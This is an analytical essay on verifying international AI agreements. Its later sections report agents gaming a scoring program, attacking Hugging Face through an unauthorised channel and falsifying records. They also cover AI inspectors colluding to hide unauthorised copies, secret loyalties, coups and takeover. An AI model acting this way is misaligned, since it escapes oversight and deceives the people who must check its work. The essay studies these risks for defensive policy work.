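After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors for years, although it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. The worst disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. A sealed detector that reported only "weapons" or "no weapons" would have helped little, because inspectors would still have had to carry it through the rooms where Saddam lived and interview his bodyguards.

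Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for a popular explanation of Iraq's behaviour, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he had weapons of mass destruction. If this had been true, no cryptographic tool could have helped, because he would have wanted to hide whether he had the weapons, which is exactly what verification would have revealed.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen, and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. A zero-knowledge proof could have solved part of this problem by letting Britain prove that its stocks were below a limit without revealing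 how far below. But France would still have wanted to search for undeclared depots, and a proof about declared stocks would not have shown how quickly Germany could turn airliners into bombers.

The 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles, is the best precedent for a discreet check. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. From 1986 it proposed intrusive inspections at just one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments judged this risk to their secrets acceptable and signed.

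In March 1990, Soviet officials moved several missiles out of a factory without letting American inspectors scan them, because the two sides still disagreed about how the large X-ray scanner at the factory gate should operate.

The location of a declared data centre is known, and engineers can monitor the cables that leave it. Discreet checks should therefore make it much easier to agree on monitoring declared sites, but finding hidden ones would still take access that many governments would consider dangerous.

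Coe and Vaynman also expect the trade-off to be worse when a site holds other secrets. A data centre that trains commercial models and also processes intelligence is harder to open to inspection than one that does only commercial work. A could move its military work to separate buildings and exclude them from the agreement, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. B would then have to worry about those buildings. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the related difficulty that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. AI is a strong example, since hospitals and air forces can use the same chips.

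### Equipment that both sides can trust

Arms controllers have worked for decades on information barriers, the devices described earlier that check a warhead and show a red or green light. An inspector would like to take the device home after a measurement to check that the host has not rigged it, but the host is unlikely to release electronics that have just measured a warhead.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a project to let the agency's inspectors verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. Its engineers designed a system to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Opening the equipment during a measurement would cut the power. The partners ended the initiative in 2002 with much of the technical and legal work done. Russian scientists demonstrated a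 full system, built with American support, only in 2009.

Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007. They designed an information barrier together, using simple parts that both could examine, and built identical copies so that each side could take some apart. They also rehearsed inspections. In one exercise, Norway played a country with nuclear weapons, Britain played one without them, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The two countries, which are close allies, had a working prototype by 2015, eight years after they started.

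No treaty has adopted either device, most immediately because no treaty has required inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead. New START, the 2010 agreement between the United States and Russia, limited deployed warheads, but its inspectors counted covered objects on missiles and used simple neutron detectors only to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. The Trilateral Initiative never obliged either state to hand over plutonium, and interest in it faded after both countries changed presidents.

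Even the simpler inspections have now stopped. The United States and Russia suspended visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia then suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The treaty's five-year extension, described in CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, began on 5 February 2021 and ran out in February 2026, so no treaty now provides for American and Russian inspectors to return. The IAEA still inspects civilian nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons, but those inspections don't verify the American and Russian arsenals.

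### Suspicion of foreign chips

AI verification would depend on equipment far more complicated than a neutron detector, and each side already distrusts the other's equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American proposals that exported chips report their location. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

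Researchers have proposed using chip features such as location checks and remote permissions to verify an agreement on AI. If the United States first imposes these features to enforce export controls, China will probably see them as tools to be used against it, and may reject them later as part of a treaty.

China may also use fewer American chips. In November 2026 US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 while China builds its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An agreement that relied on features in Nvidia's chips would then fail to cover a growing share of China's computing.

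Britain has tried the obvious remedy of inspecting the foreign equipment. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff could examine its source code. A board led by British intelligence officials later oversaw the centre, and in 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks. In 2020, after American sanctions disrupted Huawei's chip supply, the government ordered phone companies to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. A rival military would lack the strong commercial reason Huawei had to cooperate during those ten years.

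Buying from a neutral country isn't a reliable solution either, and any government offered a neutral verification device will remember the case of Crypto AG. More than 100 governments bought cipher machines from this Swiss company. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it, and they rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

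The United States and China are the rivals that matter most for an agreement on AI, and they began serious talks on AI incidents in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. After President Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

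Trump ruled out deeper cooperation almost at once. He said the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

An incident channel requires much less than verification does, since each side decides what to report, but it still requires new institutions. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to do so. He suggested an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country as a likely trigger. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

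In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and messages mostly went directly between senior officials, according to a VOA report that cites Reuters. A memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing had also announced in September, was unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement within the American government. The two militaries still held talks that month, in Washington on crisis communications and in Shanghai on unsafe encounters.

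Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work in practice.

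A commitment to have a human make every decision to attack would be extremely hard to verify. An inspector would have to know whether an officer had really made the decision or had just approved a computer's recommendation. The records that could show this are among the most secret a military has. A country could also remove the human from the process with a software update on the day a war began.

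Five days after the summit, Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese and Western researchers, published a more systematic approach. The tools described earlier fit their three headings of oversight, proofs and infrastructure fairly well:

| Approach | Tools that seem to fit it | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Audits, site visits and interviews | Inspectors see more than they need to |
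| Proofs | Zero-knowledge proofs and signed records | Officials have to trust mathematics they can't check |
| Infrastructure | Network taps, power meters and chips that record their work | Each side suspects the other's equipment |

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others. They also discuss how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. Joint research seems a sensible place to start because it can begin before either government accepts any limit.

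### Why the leader may prefer to stay unbound

Trump's refusal makes sense on one reading of the bargaining problem. Suppose A and B are racing for an AI advantage worth 100, A has a 75% chance of winning, and racing reduces each side's payoff by 10 through spending and safety risks. Racing is then worth 65 to A and 15 to B. A would reject any deal that treated both equally, because it would get only 50, but a division of 70 to A and 30 to B would leave both better off than racing. A lead like A's therefore rules out the equal limits that negotiators usually find easiest to justify, but not every agreement.

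The lagging side may not accept such a division. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, argued after the September summit that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. If B puts its own chance of winning at 50%, racing is worth 40 to it. A wants at least 65, so together they want more than there is to divide. B would have to see A's best models to learn that it was wrong, and showing them would give away part of A's lead.

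American companies hold a version of this view. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. A company can consistently want both a lead and an agreement, since a leader may negotiate better terms. But a government that treats its lead as the main source of safety will be reluctant to accept limits or inspections that might reduce that lead.

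A government may also doubt that its rival would be punished for cheating. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to accuse others of violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. In an earlier example, a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50 meant that a detection rate above 20% would deter cheating. If the victim acts on only half of the violations it detects, the rate has to exceed 40%. Better sensors can make up for some hesitation, but they cannot deter cheating if the victim never responds.

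### Secrecy laws and missing expertise

Even when governments want an agreement, their own laws may forbid the checks needed to verify it. US law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment someone creates it, and officials need special authority to share it. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

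Lawmakers wrote most rules on sharing information for documents that people could read, so it is often unclear how they apply to encrypted data or cryptographic proofs. The United States has partly updated its export rules, so that sending controlled technical data abroad no longer counts as an export if the data stays strongly encrypted all the way to the recipient. However, the exemption does not cover data that someone deliberately stores in China or Russia, the countries with which the United States would most need it for an arms agreement.

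Officials also have to decide whether to believe a proof that they can't check themselves. In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against the voting machines used in a federal election, holding that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. A parliament asked to ratify a treaty could reasonably set a similar standard for verifying compliance, and a zero-knowledge proof would not meet it.

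Governments could rely on their own cryptographers, but experts can miss or hide a flaw. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a random number generator from the National Security Agency. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion. Rivals would want to choose such constants jointly and have time to study every part of a protocol.

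China would also have to decide who would represent it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight ministries, agencies and other bodies with a stake in AI risk, as well as new technical networks, and finds that none clearly has the authority to evaluate the most advanced models. It describes a similar problem in American institutions. Both countries need evaluators who can agree on definitions and have enough authority to sustain an agreement. The Asia Society expects this to take at least one to two years and to produce several overlapping arrangements instead of a single treaty.

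### Antitrust law and rival companies

Competition law is a further obstacle for companies because it limits what rivals may agree to do. If two AI developers make conditional commitments, each agreeing to pause training if the other does, this may count under American antitrust law as an agreement to restrict output, which courts often condemn without weighing its benefits.

A safety motive may not protect firms from antitrust law. In the 1970s an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that the law assumes competition is good for the public and that companies can't argue otherwise.

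Cryptography does not protect companies from antitrust claims if the result lets them coordinate. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using confidential data from their competitors. Landlords could use the recommendations without seeing competitors' records, but the department argued that the arrangement still reduced competition. RealPage agreed in 2025 to restrict its use of such data, without admitting wrongdoing. A multiparty computation that recommended prices or release dates to AI companies would raise the same concern.

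Sharing safety data is less risky. For years, American regulators told health-care companies that they would normally not challenge surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and none accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The Boston wage study, with more than 100 employers, would have met a standard like this, but a survey of three or four leading AI laboratories would have too few contributors. The regulators withdrew the guidance in 2023, so companies are now less certain about what is safe.

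Governments can remove most of this antitrust risk. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act also lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment for the pandemic. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact between AI companies, but a much smaller one to an agreement that a government supports.

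### The case for moving quickly

Optimists reply that governments seem uninterested partly because they don't yet have a reliable way to check what a rival is doing. Coe and Vaynman's history gives this some support. Talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded, and they attribute the difference to better satellites. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology.

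Interest is also growing in both the US and China. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In Beijing, Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data. Amodo proposes that the two sides agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check and keep everything else private, including customer data and unrelated details of the data centres.

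Rivals have occasionally adopted new systems very fast:

| System | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Ten weeks from agreement to operation in 1963 |
| INF Treaty inspections | Under seven months from signing to the first inspection in 1988 |
| Apple and Google's system for warning phone users of exposure to Covid-19 | 40 days from announcement to release in 2020 |
| Trilateral Initiative | Six years of work, with no inspections |
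| British–Norwegian information barrier | Eight years to a working prototype, with no use in a treaty |

The Washington-Moscow hotline overcame distrust of equipment. Both governments used a commercial cipher machine made in Norway, and each supplied the random tapes that encrypted its own messages, so neither had to reveal its own cipher technology or rely on the other's. Apple and Google's Covid-19 exposure notification system showed that two competitors could agree on a privacy-preserving protocol, in which phones exchanged random codes instead of locations.

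The fast projects all met an urgent need, mostly with existing technology. The hotline agreement followed the Cuban missile crisis and specified the cable route and the machines. In mid-November 2026, the AI incident channel was less than eight weeks old, so it had not yet taken longer than the hotline, but VOA's experts were still discussing what should trigger a message. Verifying a limit on AI training would be a much larger task than setting up either channel.

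Sceptics doubt that better tools would change many minds. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two sides must be willing to make a deal before they consider how to enforce it, and that this willingness seems absent today. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya thinks the lack of verification partly explains why people see an AI arms race as inevitable, but he reports no clear consensus on how much a tested, ready system would change governments' decisions.

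Political willingness can also change suddenly. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. The Trilateral Initiative began in such a period, when Washington and Moscow were cooperating unusually closely, but its equipment was not ready until that period had ended. An AI agreement could fail the same way if engineers wait for governments to ask for the tools. Governments may never use them, but building and testing them now would cost little compared with the data centres they are meant to monitor.

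## Whether the tools help divided humans or cohesive AI systems more

Both governments and AI systems could use these tools, so the tools would narrow the cohesion gap between humans and AI systems only if they helped humans more. Which side gains more depends partly on how well AI systems can coordinate without them.

### Why AI systems might merge

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. A merger avoids some of these costs, but the new company's owners then face agency costs, which come from managers and staff serving themselves and from the effort to prevent it. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AI systems could merge without lasting agency costs. Two AIs would build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and give it everything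 they own and know. They would have to check its goals only once, while building it.

Such a merger would remove both of Fearon's main obstacles, because the new AI has no partner to hide information from and neither of the original AIs is left to break the deal. Dai thought a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent. Minds that can't merge could rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party checking that everyone had done so. He noted that this might stop when only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

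Dai returned to the subject in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably alongside far more capable AIs if both relied on the same laws, because the AIs would need those laws to keep peace among themselves. Dai replied that merged AIs would not need them for that. He also argued that a corrigible AI, meaning one its owners can shut down or alter, may be unable to merge with an AI that isn't corrigible.

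Suppose A's government can change its AI's goals, while no one controls a second, unaligned AI. If the two AIs merged and A kept its power over the result, A could delete the unaligned AI's goals, so the unaligned AI would refuse to merge. If A gave up that power, it would lose its main protection against a faulty system. A and B would have similar trouble merging their own AIs. They could require both governments to agree before stopping the joint system, but then neither could stop it alone in an emergency. If merging gives a large advantage, developers who keep their AIs under control will be at a disadvantage against those who don't.

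### Obstacles to a merger

The AIs would still have to agree on the weights. Suppose X and Y own 60% and 40% of their combined resources and weight their goals accordingly. One unit of resources produces one point for X's goal or three points for Y's. A unit spent on X's goal therefore adds 0.6 to the weighted total, while a unit spent on Y's adds 1.2. The merged AI would spend everything on Y's goal, and X would get nothing. X could ask for different weights or a guaranteed share of the resources. But to decide what to ask for, X must know how many points a unit of resources produces for each goal, and Y may have a reason to misstate this.

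They would also have to verify the successor. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. That may be true of a short program with an explicit goal, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and nobody can reliably read a network's goals from its weights. Researchers have already built models with secret loyalties, and X could similarly train the successor to secretly favour X. Advanced AIs might be better than human auditors at detecting this, but they would start with the same problem A and B face in choosing an inspector.

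Copies of the same model seem most likely to unite. However, companies train copies further for different jobs, and even identical copies can be rivals if each wants as many chips as possible for itself. AIs may also find it harder than people do to punish a partner that breaks a deal, since a program can copy itself to a computer where nobody will find it.

Sceptics of a sudden AI takeover add that the ability to coordinate grows gradually. They expect AIs to be only modestly better at it than humans when humans start handing over control, so people would see power concentrating and could respond. The AIs that work for humans would also be improving. These are good reasons to doubt that a perfectly unified group of AIs will appear suddenly, but they don't show that the gap in coordination between AIs and humans will stay small. Developers have a commercial reason to build AIs that work well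 together, and they can try many more kinds of mind than evolution did. People may also see a danger early and still fail to act, as they have with climate change.

AIs could endanger outsiders without merging, by making agreements with one another as rival states have done. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European empires that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African representatives present.

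### Who gains when coordination gets cheaper

As an invented example, suppose humans lose 40% of their effort to coordination costs, while a group of misaligned AIs that already acts almost as one loses 5%. From 100 units of resources, humans then get 60 units of useful work and the AIs get 95, so humans need about 58% more resources to match the AIs.

Now suppose new tools halve both losses. Humans get 80 units and the AIs get 97.5. Human output has grown by a third and the AIs' by less than 3%, and humans now need only 22% more resources to keep up. In general, if a group loses a share *f* of its effort and the tools remove a share *s* of that loss, its output grows by

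*sf*/(1 − *f*).

The AIs have little left to gain, since even perfect tools would add only five units. If the tools halved the AIs' losses, humans would gain as much by cutting just 4% of their own.

This also makes Dai's point about corrigible AIs less worrying. Such AIs may be unable to merge, but they can still trade, and the tools make trading easier. If the human side could cut its losses to 5%, a full merger would raise its output by only about 5%.

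The argument depends on the AIs being united already. If they are instead separate systems with different goals, and lose 60% of their effort to coordination problems, they have more to gain from the tools than humans do.

| Case | Human output | AI output | AI output divided by human output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United AIs; tools halve both losses | 60 → 80 | 95 → 97.5 | 1.58 → 1.22 |
| Separate AIs; tools halve both losses | 60 → 80 | 40 → 70 | 0.67 → 0.88 |
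| Separate AIs; tools halve human losses and remove three quarters of AI losses | 60 → 80 | 40 → 85 | 0.67 → 1.06 |
| Separate AIs; tools halve AI losses and humans don't adopt them | 60 → 60 | 40 → 70 | 0.67 → 1.17 |

The third case is plausible because many of the tools suit software better than governments. An AI can show its code to another AI, or run on a chip that attests to which code is running, but a president can't prove their intentions this way. AIs could also adopt a new protocol within minutes, without waiting for a parliament to ratify it.

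The model also assumes that effort adds up, but some agreements fail completely if one member breaks them. If ten developers agree to pause and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the pause has a 60% chance of holding. Raising each developer's reliability to 99% increases that to 90%. The same improvement would help a secret plot among ten AIs just as much, since any of them might report the others.

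### A swarm that cooperated

Whether AIs are closer to the united or the separate case is partly an empirical question. The most striking evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

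OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they shared an interest in fooling the program that scored them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that program worked.

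The agents divided up the work. One handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their assignments on. The agents developed conventions for claiming jobs and vetoing risky actions, but still sometimes came into conflict. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she had not expected this, and that the agents did not free-ride on one another's work.

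There is also no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. If each of the 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, like the 300 people in the earlier example, the chance that none would report it would have been less than one in a thousand. Copies of one model don't make independent choices, so adding more of them may not make a leak much more likely.

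These numbers are weaker evidence of general AI cohesion than they appear. About 95% of the agents were instances of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. One researcher noted that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in some situations, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The agents also had nearly the same goal. The incident therefore shows that similar agents with a common interest can organise themselves without permission, but it is much weaker evidence about agents with different goals.

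### Teams that did not

Experiments with agents serving different people have found much less cohesion. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. One test had 4 to 16 researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, another had four programmers who needed their code approved before a deadline, and a third had urgent patients who needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could message one another. The first two rows show value as a share of the best possible result, and the last shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

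| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | Share of the result lost | Team with the best remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 53% | Better than the single agent in groups of four or eight |
| Code approval | 92% | 81% | 12% | 97% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 16% | 95% |

All these losses exceed the 5% that the toy model assumed for united AIs. Larger teams were often less active. As teams sharing a budget grew from 4 to 16, the proportion of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. More communication did not always help. Opus 5 agents at the clinic did better when they could not message one another, though they could still read shared patient notes.

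The remedies were simple, however. In the budget test, adding an agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value was enough. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams mainly needed clearer instructions about booking urgent patients. If such small changes can remove most of the loss, AIs that coordinate badly now may soon improve. The results also suggest that people whose interests only partly conflict may do better with one trusted mediator than with separate delegates.

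*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found similar weaknesses in agents that were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help one another without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Both OpenAI models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

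*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports that pairs of agents with different information did worse on problems that either could have solved alone, partly because they invented facts that neither had stated. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams that had to gather resources and build things together averaged near 6% on both easy and hard tasks. The survey *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites an analysis of seven systems on more than 200 tasks, which found that teams often gained very little over a single agent.

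Agents with incompatible goals can even fight. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), described in *When AI Agents Clash*, three Claude agents worked on the same software project with conflicting instructions and did not know about one another. Each treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction, and they went as far as disabling one another's accounts.

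The incident and the experiments are compatible if cohesion depends mainly on shared goals. Today's agents seem able to unite when they share goals, but they seem to coordinate poorly when they don't. Among AIs, those with different goals also have the most to gain from better tools.

### Collusion between the AIs of rival states

Using two AI inspectors, one from each side, protects A and B against a model that secretly favours one of them, but not if both models prefer to escape human control. Suppose each state's leading AI is running unauthorised copies of itself on spare chips, and each inspector finds them. The inspectors could use a conditional commitment, each staying silent about the copies as long as the other does. Both would then report that all is well, and A and B would take the matching reports as strong evidence that this was true.

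Privacy would make collusion among the AIs harder to detect. A sealed computer that stops government B from reading government A's secrets also stops people from reading what the AIs inside it tell one another. The governments could keep an encrypted log that they can open only together, but opening it would expose some of the secrets they wanted to protect.

The two sides can reduce the danger of collusion by giving the inspectors no way to communicate. The earlier limit of 80 bits per session would also help, because it leaves little room for hidden messages. But copies of one model might collude without communicating, since each could predict what the other would do. Inspectors from different developers would be less predictable to each other. The two sides should also test the inspectors by planting violations that both models have a reason to hide. They still shouldn't rely on isolation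 alone, because OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack.

### Relying on AI to check AI

AI inspectors, negotiators and arbiters are useful only if they serve the people who appoint them. If humans can't build aligned AI, easier negotiation between AI delegates won't help them much. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how soon humans can come to depend on AI inspectors. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and more than a million entries from the message board. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

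The investigators found that the AI made errors a competent human researcher would have avoided, and that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It may have made the agents' conduct sound better, or their coordination more impressive, than it was. The investigators did not notice the AI lying, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had. One of them half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). But they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

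The records were not fully reliable either, since about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified to show a different action from the one they took. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. An arms inspector could not safely assume that falsified records would be small and obvious, or that they were not meant to fool people. Inspectors should therefore prefer records from devices outside an AI's control, such as the network taps and power meters described earlier.

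Some tools, such as multiparty computation, zero-knowledge proofs and simple escrow contracts, don't need an aligned AI because they follow fixed rules that people can study. But they run on software, and AI models can find flaws in it, as they already have in smart contracts. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. A misaligned AI that found one in a widely used verification system could cheat everyone who relied on it, while humans continued to trust the system's results.

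### Software with a proof

AI could also help defenders by writing formal proofs that software is correct. A formal proof is a series of logical steps showing that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input, not just the ones that were tested. A small program called a proof checker can verify every step.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed their main proof in 2009. They wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of code, and the project's proof work took about 20 person-years. If AI made this kind of work a hundred times faster, it would take one person about ten weeks.

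Writing such proofs is an unusually good use of AI that nobody fully trusts, because the checker will reject a false proof even if a misaligned model submits it. A and B could each write their own checker and run both on the same proof.

The model could still prove that a program meets a flawed specification. For example, an escrow program's specification might require it to release the deposit after three inspector signatures, but not require the signatures to come from different people. A program that accepts three signatures from one inspector could then pass. People have to read the specification closely to catch such errors, which is practical if it is short. They have no comparable specification for an AI inspector's judgement.

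Proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware. A proof about the missile-comparison program would not stop someone from attaching a $159 circuit board to the server's memory. This approach is therefore best suited to small programs on hardware that both sides guard, such as the software in a network tap. AI may find flaws in existing systems faster than anyone can replace those systems with proven ones, so A and B would do well to start with the few components that everything else depends on.

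### Cartels and coups

Humans can misuse easier coordination too. Forethought warns that confidential tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups. AI companies could use them to collude against the rest of society. Automated deals might also make people more selfish by making them depend less on a reputation for decency.

Conspirators also face a commitment problem. Ten generals might each be willing to join a coup only if at least five others did, but fear arrest for saying so. A private computation could count the willing generals and reveal their names only if there were at least six. Citizens could use the same method to organise a general strike against the coup. Because both groups rely on secrecy, a technical rule can't easily allow one use and prevent the other.

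The argument about diminishing returns suggests the public should gain more. A small group with a clear common interest can already coordinate fairly easily, as Forethought points out, while millions of citizens can't. But a small group can also adopt a new tool much faster, and a wealthy one can afford more AI to run it. In the toy model, the plotters could gain more than the public simply because the public had not yet started using the tools.

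AI could also remove the plotters' need for other people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group might seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Heads of AI projects could build secret loyalties into systems that governments later use, such as military robots. Officials with exclusive access to very advanced AI could use its abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking to gain power. Today a coup can fail because too many people refuse to take part or warn someone, and replacing those people with AI would remove that protection.

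As safeguards, Davidson and colleagues recommend clear rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most advanced systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent supplier. Confidential inspection could help with the audits by letting outsiders check a company's model for hidden loyalties without receiving its weights. But an agreement between governments to keep their AI projects secret could also hide such loyalties from their own citizens. For this reason, Forethought prefers transparent tools with wide access. It regards whether the tools' benefits outweigh their harms overall as an open question.

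### Whether humans would adopt the tools in time

Commercial demand will probably spread some of the tools quickly, especially automated negotiation and arbitration. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt them later than businesses will. It also expects less investment in confidential monitoring, because the upfront costs may be large and many of the benefits go to people who don't pay for it.

Cotra's assessment is a reason to hurry. She considers the Hugging Face incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the misconduct known six months earlier. In August 2026 she expected that, within six months, leading agents would probably be able to secretly keep unauthorised copies of themselves running inside an AI company. She did not predict a takeover by then, but she worries that such agents could recruit newer models, weaken the company's security, and gradually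 gain control over its AI development. By that point, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems. This is one investigator's judgement, and the poor teamwork in the experiments is some reason to doubt it. But six months is much less than the eight years Britain and Norway needed to develop a working information barrier.

Even a short delay in humans adopting the tools could matter. In the toy model's last case, separate AIs adopt them first and overtake humans, who would regain the lead if they later halved their own losses. The AIs could foresee this, which would give them a reason to act while they were ahead. This is Fearon's problem of shifting power, with the AIs in the position of a state that expects to weaken. Humans could offer them a deal, but the AIs would have to believe that humans would still honour it after catching up.

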